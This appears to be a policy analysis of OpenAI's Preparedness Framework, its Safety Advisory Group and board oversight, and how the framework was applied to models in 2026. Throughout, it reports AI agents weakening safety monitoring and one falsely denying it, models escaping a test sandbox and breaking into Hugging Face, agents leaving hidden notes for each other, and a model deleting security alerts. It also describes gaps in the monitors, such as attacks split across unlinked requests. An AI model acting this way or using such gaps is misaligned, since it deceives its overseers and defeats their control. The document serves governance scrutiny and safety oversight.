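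OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests where it told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra respects restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for release depend more on the alignment tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

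The monitoring of Astra's use outside OpenAI also has gaps. The monitor runs while Astra works, so Astra can do harm before the monitor steps in. OpenAI said at launch that the monitor covered all external use of Astra with tools, but what it can do depends on how a developer connects to the model. Through one common interface, it can check each request and send a warning, but it can't link some requests together or automatically pause the conversation. An attack spread over many of these unlinked requests could look harmless at every step. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor on an older interface, but this matters less because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

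OpenAI comes closest to setting a pass mark when it discusses the future of this monitoring. It says it won't accept further deterioration "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that models stay aligned in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't say what the limit is.

### The missing residual risk

Version 2 requires every Safeguards Report to assess the residual risk, but the published card for Astra contains no estimate of it. OpenAI acknowledges specific weaknesses, such as monitors that might miss something, but doesn't say how much risk they create together.

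OpenAI comes closest to judging residual risk in the appendix on dots. Testers had found ways to manipulate the agents, for example by impersonating a colleague, and OpenAI had not fixed every weakness. OpenAI says it released dots anyway because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. They were also often hard to reproduce. The risks here are leaked data and unauthorized actions, which are much less serious than severe harm. But OpenAI names a remaining weakness, describes what an attacker would need to exploit it, and says why it accepts the risk. It could have done the same for the jailbreaks and the block rates without giving attackers instructions.

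### Evidence after the release

OpenAI disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which its agents misbehaved. Fortune reported in October that most of them dated from May or June, before OpenAI released Astra, so they are better evidence about its earlier safeguards than about Astra's. In the best known, agents running a hacking test broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has argued that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented this. If so, the safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI wasn't using them everywhere it needed to.

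Two cases OpenAI described in October are harder to explain this way. According to ABC News, OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish the job, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The motive matters for predicting what the agents will do next, but not for judging whether the monitoring was still working.

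In December, AISI reported that the most advanced models were getting harder to oversee, because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control the reasoning they show. OpenAI had already found both trends in Astra. OpenAI had also found in September that Astra's actions revealed more than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, but AISI found that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, more often got past a monitor with access only to their actions. If models' actions are becoming less revealing, monitoring them will be a weaker substitute for reading the models' reasoning.

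The October cases seem to trigger the review that OpenAI promised in version 2 for safeguards that "are not working as expected", because OpenAI can't have expected its agents to weaken the systems that monitor them. If the agents ran on a model rated High or Critical, the cases may also fall under the Undermining Safeguards research category, which calls for a more robust safeguards case.

AISI's findings are a less clear trigger. OpenAI knew when it released Astra that the model was harder to monitor and still judged the safeguards sufficient, so it could say it expected more evidence of this kind. The result about actions is harder to dismiss on those grounds, although OpenAI could reply that its own monitor also has access to the reasoning.

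Version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to announce such a review or publish its result, and the review could end with the same verdict. Outsiders could more easily tell when one is due if OpenAI published its efficacy thresholds. If it had said, for example, that its monitors should catch 99% of attempts to disable them, outsiders could ask how many attempts there had been and whether two failures were too many.

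## Who sits on the Safety Advisory Group, and who can overrule it?

OpenAI left many of the framework's hardest questions to judgment, such as how to weigh mixed test results and when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes those judgments first. The chief executive appoints its members from inside the company and can release a model against their advice, but a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can stop the release.

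### How the group works

In an appendix to version 2, OpenAI says the SAG should bring "a diversity of perspectives" to evidence about catastrophic risk. OpenAI Leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and Leadership can reappoint them to keep some experience in the group. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. It doesn't fix the number of members, require any particular expertise, or say whether Leadership can remove someone before the year is up.

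The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". The chair could therefore recommend release even if five of six members thought a model's safeguards were too weak. Version 2 doesn't require the SAG to vote or the chair to tell Leadership about dissent.

Besides advising Leadership on each release, the SAG oversees how OpenAI follows the framework, reviews proposed changes to it, and advises on investments that later models will need. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while mitigating the risk of severe harm.

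Leadership makes the final decisions and controls the resources for carrying out the framework. OpenAI says Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, so that the group can't "filibuster", or block a release by never finishing its review. But OpenAI doesn't limit this power to cases of delay, so as written, the rule would let Leadership release a model that the SAG had not looked at.

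If a risk develops suddenly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to fast-track a report while the chair works with Leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI sets no deadline for this.

OpenAI promises to keep an internal record of the reports the SAG receives and of the group's decisions and reasoning, but doesn't mention recording Leadership's reasons for rejecting the group's advice. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, though OpenAI may hold back highly sensitive details. An employee could therefore learn that the SAG had advised against releasing a model, and report a concern if OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI commits to investigating possible violations of the framework, but overruling the SAG isn't a violation.

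The SAG can choose to ask outside experts, such as biologists, for an independent opinion on the evidence. Any opinion it gets is only one part of what it considers.

### The beta and Anthropic's policy

The chain of command was the same in the 2023 beta, but OpenAI had promised the board and its own employees more information:

| | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, "in consultation with" the board | Leadership |
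| What the board receives | A monthly report by default, and the SAG's case and proposed next steps, without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and any reports that its committee requires |
| What employees can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary on request, with some limits |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results and mitigations | Outsiders test the model or its safeguards if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and testers are available |
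| Emergency drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | OpenAI "deprioritized" them in favour of continuous red-teaming |
| Can Leadership act without the SAG? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the board reverse Leadership? | Yes | Yes |

The most important change is in what the board receives. Under the beta, directors would automatically have seen the SAG's proposals, so they would have known if the chief executive was about to reject one. Under version 2, they may have to suspect a disagreement before they can ask about it. In its change log, OpenAI says only that the new version would "clarify the governance process", and gives no reason for dropping the consultation over appointments.

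Anthropic, which has two similar reports, gave one staff member more power than OpenAI gives the SAG. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the Capability Report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's chief executive therefore needed the officer's agreement, while OpenAI's can proceed alone. However, the officer was an insider, Jared Kaplan, who is one of Anthropic's founders.

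### What outsiders know about the SAG

OpenAI describes the SAG as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders" but doesn't name them in the framework. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in April 2025 that the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of the other members or named a later chair.

More is known about the Preparedness team, which does much of the technical work that the SAG reviews. Aleksander Madry, on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it when the beta came out, according to The Edge Singapore. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness to run the framework's technical strategy. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February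 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

OpenAI has published some of the SAG's conclusions, such as its finding that o3 was below High. But there seems to be no public case of the group splitting, delaying a release or being overruled by Leadership. OpenAI keeps the record of the group's deliberations internal, so outsiders can infer little from this about its independence, including whether it always agrees with the chief executive or he often overrules it.

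Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a slowdown in Astra's development. The SAG may have been behind it, because the SAG's job is to make the kind of finding that led to the slowdown. But when OpenAI wrote that its evidence had "led us to conclude" that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, it didn't specify whether "us" meant the SAG, Leadership or both.

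In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. Even if this is true, it isn't evidence about the SAG, because OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a month before it announced the group.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

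The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is separate from the SAG and consists of board members. Altman was one of the four directors who led it when OpenAI set it up in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder lists three other members, and Altman is not among them.

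The committee gained firmer powers when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as investors, and its nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI has its headquarters in California and its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan. They agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) include these on the SSC:

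- It remains a committee of the nonprofit, not of the company.
- It can require safety measures, including halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not investors' financial interests.

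California also required a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

These powers go further than those in version 2, under which the SSC can review decisions and the board can reverse them. The SSC can now halt a release itself, even without a finding that the model has crossed a threshold. That could help if the SAG wrongly clears a dangerous model, because the SSC could still demand safeguards that the framework didn't require. Its remit also extends beyond severe harm. Kolter told the Associated Press that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and Fortune (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that damages people's mental health.

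The states can enforce the commitments. Under California's agreement, disputes go to a court in San Francisco. Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter and promised, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit." But OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" and didn't answer questions about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence, according to KPBS (2025).

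Some evidence suggests that the SSC uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said that the committee had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that had criticized the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the SSC acted.

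It would be especially useful to know what the SAG had recommended in those two cases. The committee may have been correcting the SAG, if the SAG had recommended release, or backing it against the chief executive, if it had recommended waiting and Leadership disagreed. The committee may also just have wanted more time to read the evidence.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the SSC has the capacity for close oversight. Its members are part-time directors, and the report found no public sign that they have dedicated staff. They probably depend on OpenAI's employees to tell them what the tests mean and which results are worrying. The report also notes that every nonprofit director except Kolter sat on the company's board, and that two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

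OpenAI has since addressed some of these concerns. By early September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, had added Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, which seems to satisfy the states' condition that at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, not sit on that board. His appointment gives the committee another member who can judge technical evidence for himself, but it doesn't give the committee a staff.

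### Can the SAG be independent?

The SAG's members advise the chief executive who appoints them, and this could affect their advice even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose the chair advises against releasing a model that OpenAI needs to keep up with a rival. The chief executive can release it anyway, and may decide a few months later whether the chair serves another term. A chief executive will tend to appoint people who share his view of acceptable risk, and members who expect to lose an argument may settle for a milder recommendation. There is no public evidence that either has happened at OpenAI, but version 2 contains little to prevent it.

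The problem is worse because the SAG's confidence largely determines whether safeguards count as sufficient. Replacing a cautious chair with a less cautious one could therefore change the verdict even if the evidence stayed the same.

The usual reply is that a company needs one person who is accountable for its decisions, with the board as a check on that person. The beta provided for both by naming Leadership as the final decision-maker and letting the board overrule it. If a committee could veto releases, its members could blame one another for a bad decision, but when the chief executive decides, the board knows whom to hold responsible. The rule against filibusters can also make OpenAI safer, because it lets the chief executive withdraw a dangerous model immediately, without waiting for the SAG to meet. Insiders also know the systems well and can see evidence that OpenAI might not show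 to outsiders.

This is a good reason to make the SAG advisory, but not to let the chief executive choose its members. The nonprofit's board could appoint the chair and still leave the decision on each release to the chief executive. Directors would then get advice from someone whose position didn't depend on the chief executive they supervise.

The board can also act as a check only on decisions it hears about. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that the SSC oversees major model releases, and Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee sees the evidence before a release. A serious dispute over a major release would therefore probably reach it. It's less clear that the committee would hear about a dispute over a model that only OpenAI's own staff use, or over whether the framework covers a model.

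### Does the framework guarantee anything?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that version 2 of the framework doesn't bind OpenAI to any particular safety practice. The paper uses affordance theory, which began in psychology and explains how an object's design makes some actions easier or harder. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents entry.

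They apply the same idea to the text of version 2. For Leadership, the SAG and the SSC, they sort clauses by whether each one requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action. Demanding and refusing are the strongest, because people can't work around them. Some of their classifications bear directly on the SAG:

| What version 2 says | How Coggins and colleagues classify it |
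|---|---|
| Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair | *Requests* that the chief executive alone determine who carries out risk evaluations |
| The SAG will try to make its recommendations non-disruptive | *Requests* undisruptive safety advice |
| Leadership can decide without the SAG | *Allows* the chief executive to bypass evaluations, and *refuses* to let the SAG block this |
| The board may reverse a decision | *Requests* that the board step in when necessary |

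They conclude that version 2 requests some safety measures but demands none. The only clause they classify as a refusal, the firmest restriction they find, bars filibusters by the safety advisers. They also find that the framework gives low priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 categories of risk in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database. They argue that it encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

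Coggins and colleagues are right about the chief executive's powers, but their main conclusion follows partly from their definitions. They count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". No company's policy could pass that test on its wording alone, so the result can't distinguish a strict policy from a lax one. Comparing version 2 with Anthropic's policy, under which the chief executive needed another person's agreement, would have been more informative.

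Their point about "medium" models is also weak. They infer encouragement to release these models from OpenAI's decision to drop the word, but the beta had already openly permitted such releases. They also claim that Altman co-leads the SSC, based on the May 2024 announcement, but Kolter's committee had replaced that arrangement a year before their paper appeared. This undermines one of their reasons for doubting the board as a check. Another reason, that the board tried and failed to hold Altman to account in 2023, still has some force. The directors dismissed him that November, but he was back within days and most of them left the board.

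The paper acknowledges that it covers only one document and three sets of decision-makers, and that it doesn't systematically examine how the framework interacts with the law. The legal question became more important a month later, when OpenAI made its commitments to California and Delaware. Those commitments come much closer to a demand than anything in version 2, because the states can go to court if OpenAI takes away the SSC's authority. But they only give the committee the power to halt a release, without specifying any release it must halt.

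The SAG has less legal protection. California's AI safety law, SB 53, exposes OpenAI to penalties if it fails to follow its Frontier Governance Framework. Not For Private Gain reports that the framework omits the SAG's responsibility for approving threat models, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and judging whether safeguards are sufficient. If so, OpenAI could apparently take these decisions away from the SAG without breaking the framework.

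## What happened when the framework did not settle what was required?

Twice in 2026, OpenAI had to interpret the framework before applying it. In February, the company and its critics disagreed about whether version 2 required safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In August, OpenAI needed a standard for Critical models but had never published one.

### The rule on misalignment

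OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

Three passages in version 2 affect what OpenAI then had to do about misalignment:

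| Place in version 2 | Content |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at High: required safeguards | Safeguards against misalignment, at the High standard, for large-scale internal deployment |
| Cybersecurity at High: the risk | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk |
| Long-range autonomy, a Research Category: potential response | If a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a Safeguards Report on misalignment |

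Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, with no human directing it.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" because it could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, or that the model was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself outside the company. OpenAI therefore released the model with a Safeguards Report on misuse by hackers, which the SAG had found sufficient, but apparently without one on misalignment.

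The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI didn't think its existing protections were good enough for such a report. For five months it had been monitoring the coding agents its staff used, but the monitor reviewed their actions only afterwards, so it couldn't stop an agent from doing harm or disabling other safeguards.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, citing proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the SAG.

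Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), and thought the rule as written was also the better policy. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The critics have the better argument about the text. Autonomy appears only in the description of the risk, not as a condition for the required safeguards. The passage on long-range autonomy already covers models that have this ability and a High rating in any category, so the cybersecurity rule would add little if it had the same condition.

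OpenAI could reply that the passage on autonomy lists only a "potential response", so the cybersecurity rule still makes the requirement firm. It could also appeal to the rule's purpose. The only danger version 2 gives as a reason for these safeguards depends on autonomy, so without autonomy the safeguards would have no stated purpose.

Version 2 of the framework already allowed OpenAI to argue in the Safeguards Report itself that the model lacked autonomous capability. If OpenAI had accepted that the rule applied and made that argument in the report, it would have needed evidence that the model couldn't act autonomously, whereas the reading it chose let it skip the report as long as it hadn't found evidence that the model could.

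This was a big difference because OpenAI, as it wrote in the card, lacked "robust evaluations" of autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on the command line. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on the current version, up from 64% for its predecessor.

The rest of the evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated network attacks. In one, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alert system, and deleted the alerts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks that Irregular gave it to plan and carry out.

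None of this proves or rules out that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should therefore have treated the model as autonomous, which would have triggered the safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading. He had just praised OpenAI for using the same reasoning to rate the model High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had spent months preparing the misuse safeguards that the cybersecurity rating required, but it didn't yet have the protections that the same caution about autonomy would have required. This doesn't prove that OpenAI applied different standards of proof for convenience, but it gave no other reason for doing so.

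The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding or penalty seems to have become public since. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's own later account of the dispute. She puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and points out that no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a model ships.

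Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI did break the law, but he sees a drawback in enforcing it here. Enforcement would punish OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest that it hadn't met it, while a company with a vaguer framework would have had nothing to violate.

OpenAI's legal position changed in May 2026, when it named its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that counts under California's law. OpenAI (2026) still said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The governance framework defines its top two levels of cyber capability in almost the same words that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework uses for High and Critical. Unlike version 2, it doesn't list specific safeguards for each level, so the Midas Project would probably find the same complaint harder to make today.

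### The Hugging Face incident

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had confined the models to a sandbox whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software packages.

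The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. They found a previously unknown flaw in the package service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers, and got into its systems with the help of stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The company stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

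OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months before the attack. They left each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know existed.

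The incident reopened the February dispute. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the model that attacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The safeguards might not have prevented the attack, because the rule covers large-scale internal deployment and the attack happened during a test. But to write a Safeguards Report on misalignment, OpenAI would have had to list the ways a model could get around its controls, and doing that in February might have led someone to ask which test runs had no monitor.

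Outside experts also asked whether the models had already reached the Critical level. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who all thought the models appeared to have reached it. If they were right, OpenAI's duty to halt development began in July.

Johnston acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute this. The first route to Critical requires exploits for flaws "of all severity levels" in many critical systems, and the flaws used here may have been less severe than one that gives an attacker control of an operating system. The second route fits better, because the models had only the goal of passing a test and came up with the attack on Hugging Face themselves. But people could reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the strategy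 was new.

OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the rating. On 7 August, it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It said that Astra had not taken part in the attack, but didn't identify the unreleased model that had, or give that model's rating.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. When OpenAI wrote this rule in April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It doesn't appear to have made that update before Astra reached Critical.

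OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 came in this order:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls |
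| 18 August | Described the controls in more detail, said its largest planned training run was still on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra after 7 August. OpenAI said that by 18 August some of the model's training and testing met the new controls and could go ahead, while a "significant number" of other tasks were still waiting.

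Whether this broke the rule depends partly on when the rule took effect. Version 2 of the framework doesn't say whether "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger it. OpenAI had treated models as High in biology and cybersecurity on that basis. If the same standard applies to Critical, the duty to halt began on 7 August.

If only a confirmed rating counts, the duty began when OpenAI settled on the rating. OpenAI announced the rating in the same post that declared the safeguards sufficient, so Astra was never publicly rated Critical without safeguards that OpenAI considered adequate. This reading would make the rule nearly useless, because a company could keep training a model while it gathered evidence and confirm the rating only once the safeguards were ready. Version 2 partly fixes this by also requiring extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical,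 but it doesn't require a halt for those models.

OpenAI also left "further development" undefined. The large run it restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI might regard as separate models. It's unclear whether "development" includes safety tests, though it would be odd if it did, since OpenAI couldn't then find out whether its safeguards worked.

### Was there a Critical standard?

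OpenAI published something like a standard in parts over several weeks. On 7 August, it listed the kinds of controls it was adding, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights.

On 18 August, OpenAI explained how some of these measures worked. It was isolating risky tasks so that breaking into one of them, or into one supporting service, would not by itself give a model access to the internet. This addresses the route the models had used in July. A new monitoring system also checks a model's internal activity at every token it produces and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring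 added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI came closest to a general standard on 1 September, under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". It wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from getting Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards must also "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself.

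These are sensible goals, but OpenAI didn't say how it would tell whether it had met them. "Robustly" is no more precise than "sufficiently minimize". Version 2 lists more concrete security practices for High models, and an auditor could at least check whether OpenAI follows them. The August controls could become a similar list for Critical models, but OpenAI presented them as its current practice and said it was still implementing some of them.

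The order of events is also awkward for OpenAI. It described the main security controls ten days before restarting the large training run, but published the general requirements four days after the restart. Smaller-scale work on Astra had continued in the meantime.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, although it had given itself several reasons to do so. In version 2, it promised to review the framework at least once a year, but a review could end without changes. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it said that future versions would make the rule on misalignment more explicit and that internal deployment would be a "core focus". In August, it promised to "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together.

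The delay matters beyond cybersecurity because OpenAI has published no Critical standard for biology or AI self-improvement. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. Mowshowitz had warned in February that little time would pass between High and Critical in that category, because a model that can fully stand in for a research engineer would speed up work on its successors. OpenAI may therefore have to write another standard while it is already training the model it would apply to.

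### Did OpenAI follow the rule?

Several journalists thought the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra down. Axios reported that the company was doing so "as required by" the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, wrote that the company's steps followed the framework's rules for such a capable model. This reading is too generous, because version 2's only specific safeguard rule for Critical cyber models is to halt.

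It is easier to argue that OpenAI followed the rule in substance. The rule is presumably meant to stop the company from developing a Critical model with protections designed for a weaker one, and OpenAI did pause the work that fell short of its new controls. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run for longer than the two-week pause, and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Nobody outside the company forced it to announce on 7 August that Astra might be Critical.

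The two-week pause is the weakest part of this case. On 1 September, OpenAI said the pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden its training systems. OpenAI would presumably have had to fix those systems even if Astra had been far below Critical. Holding back the large run is better evidence, because OpenAI said it wanted more proof that the models were aligned before going ahead.

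OpenAI can be criticized for both writing the standard and judging, within 25 days, that it had met it, while preparing the model for release. Outside groups tested Astra and some of its safeguards, but OpenAI hasn't said that any of them reviewed the standard itself.

If OpenAI had written in 2025 that it would train a Critical model only on machines with no route to the internet, then in August 2026 it would have had to build such machines, wait, or announce that it was relaxing the rule. Because it had not written down any requirement, whatever controls it could finish by September could become the standard.

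Even a rough standard written in 2025 would have shown what OpenAI thought was necessary before a particular release depended on the answer. OpenAI could reply that a standard from then would have been worse. Its staff learned from the July attack how models get out of a sandbox, and could design controls against it. That is a good reason to revise a standard after an incident, but it doesn't justify going without one.

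OpenAI probably served the purpose of the halt rule, at least after 7 August. It is much less clear that OpenAI followed the rule itself, because it never said when the duty to halt began, what work the duty covered or which document contained the Critical standard. It paused only some of the work, which is less than anyone relying on the words "halt further development" would have expected.

### Who decides what the rules mean

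Under Version 2, no outsider has a say in what the rules mean. In February, the SAG judged whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but this autonomy mattered only because someone at OpenAI had already decided that the rule depended on it. OpenAI hasn't said who made that decision, or whether it was the SAG or Leadership that decided pausing part of the work on Astra was enough.

In February, OpenAI's interpretation removed a requirement that most readers found in the text. In August, OpenAI added controls that version 2 did not specify and delayed a major model, so it does not always choose the least demanding interpretation of its rules. But both times, it disclosed its interpretation only after it had begun acting on it, so outsiders could not object beforehand.

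Even a company that takes its policy seriously can face strong pressure to find a convenient reading of it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a very costly slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so OpenAI was applying a kind of rule that its closest rival had just given up.

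Gallagher would take the job of writing the standards away from the companies. She compares AI with financial accounting in the United States, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. She also reports the opposing view of policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that people with technical expertise should lead.

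Ball makes a good argument against putting detailed safeguards into law, but OpenAI's management need not be the only judge of what the company's promises mean. The board's Safety and Security Committee could take on that role without any new law. If the committee had been required to approve and publish an interpretation before OpenAI relied on it, the February dispute would have taken place before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI could still have added the safeguards.

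## How much of the reasoning is made public?

OpenAI publishes a lot about how its models performed in tests and what safeguards it applied, but much less about how the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and OpenAI Leadership used that evidence to reach a decision. Keeping some details secret makes attacks harder, but most of the unpublished reasoning would not help attackers.

### What OpenAI promised to publish

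For major deployments, OpenAI promises in version 2 to publish the scope of its testing, its capability tests for each Tracked Category, "our reasoning for the deployment decision", and any other context that was decisive. If the model exceeds a High threshold, OpenAI also promises to publish information about the safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not promise to publish the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) recommendation or any pass marks. OpenAI keeps only an internal record of the SAG's reasoning. The assessment of residual risk goes into the Safeguards Report, so it also stays internal.

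The answer therefore depends largely on what counts as "reasoning". Saying that OpenAI released a model because the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk would only repeat the rule. A fuller account would set out the evidence on both sides and explain why it was enough, as a judge does in a written ruling. OpenAI seems to have meant something like this when it wrote in the introduction to version 2 that it would "show externally that the safeguards are sufficient". To do so, it would have to explain what would have been insufficient.

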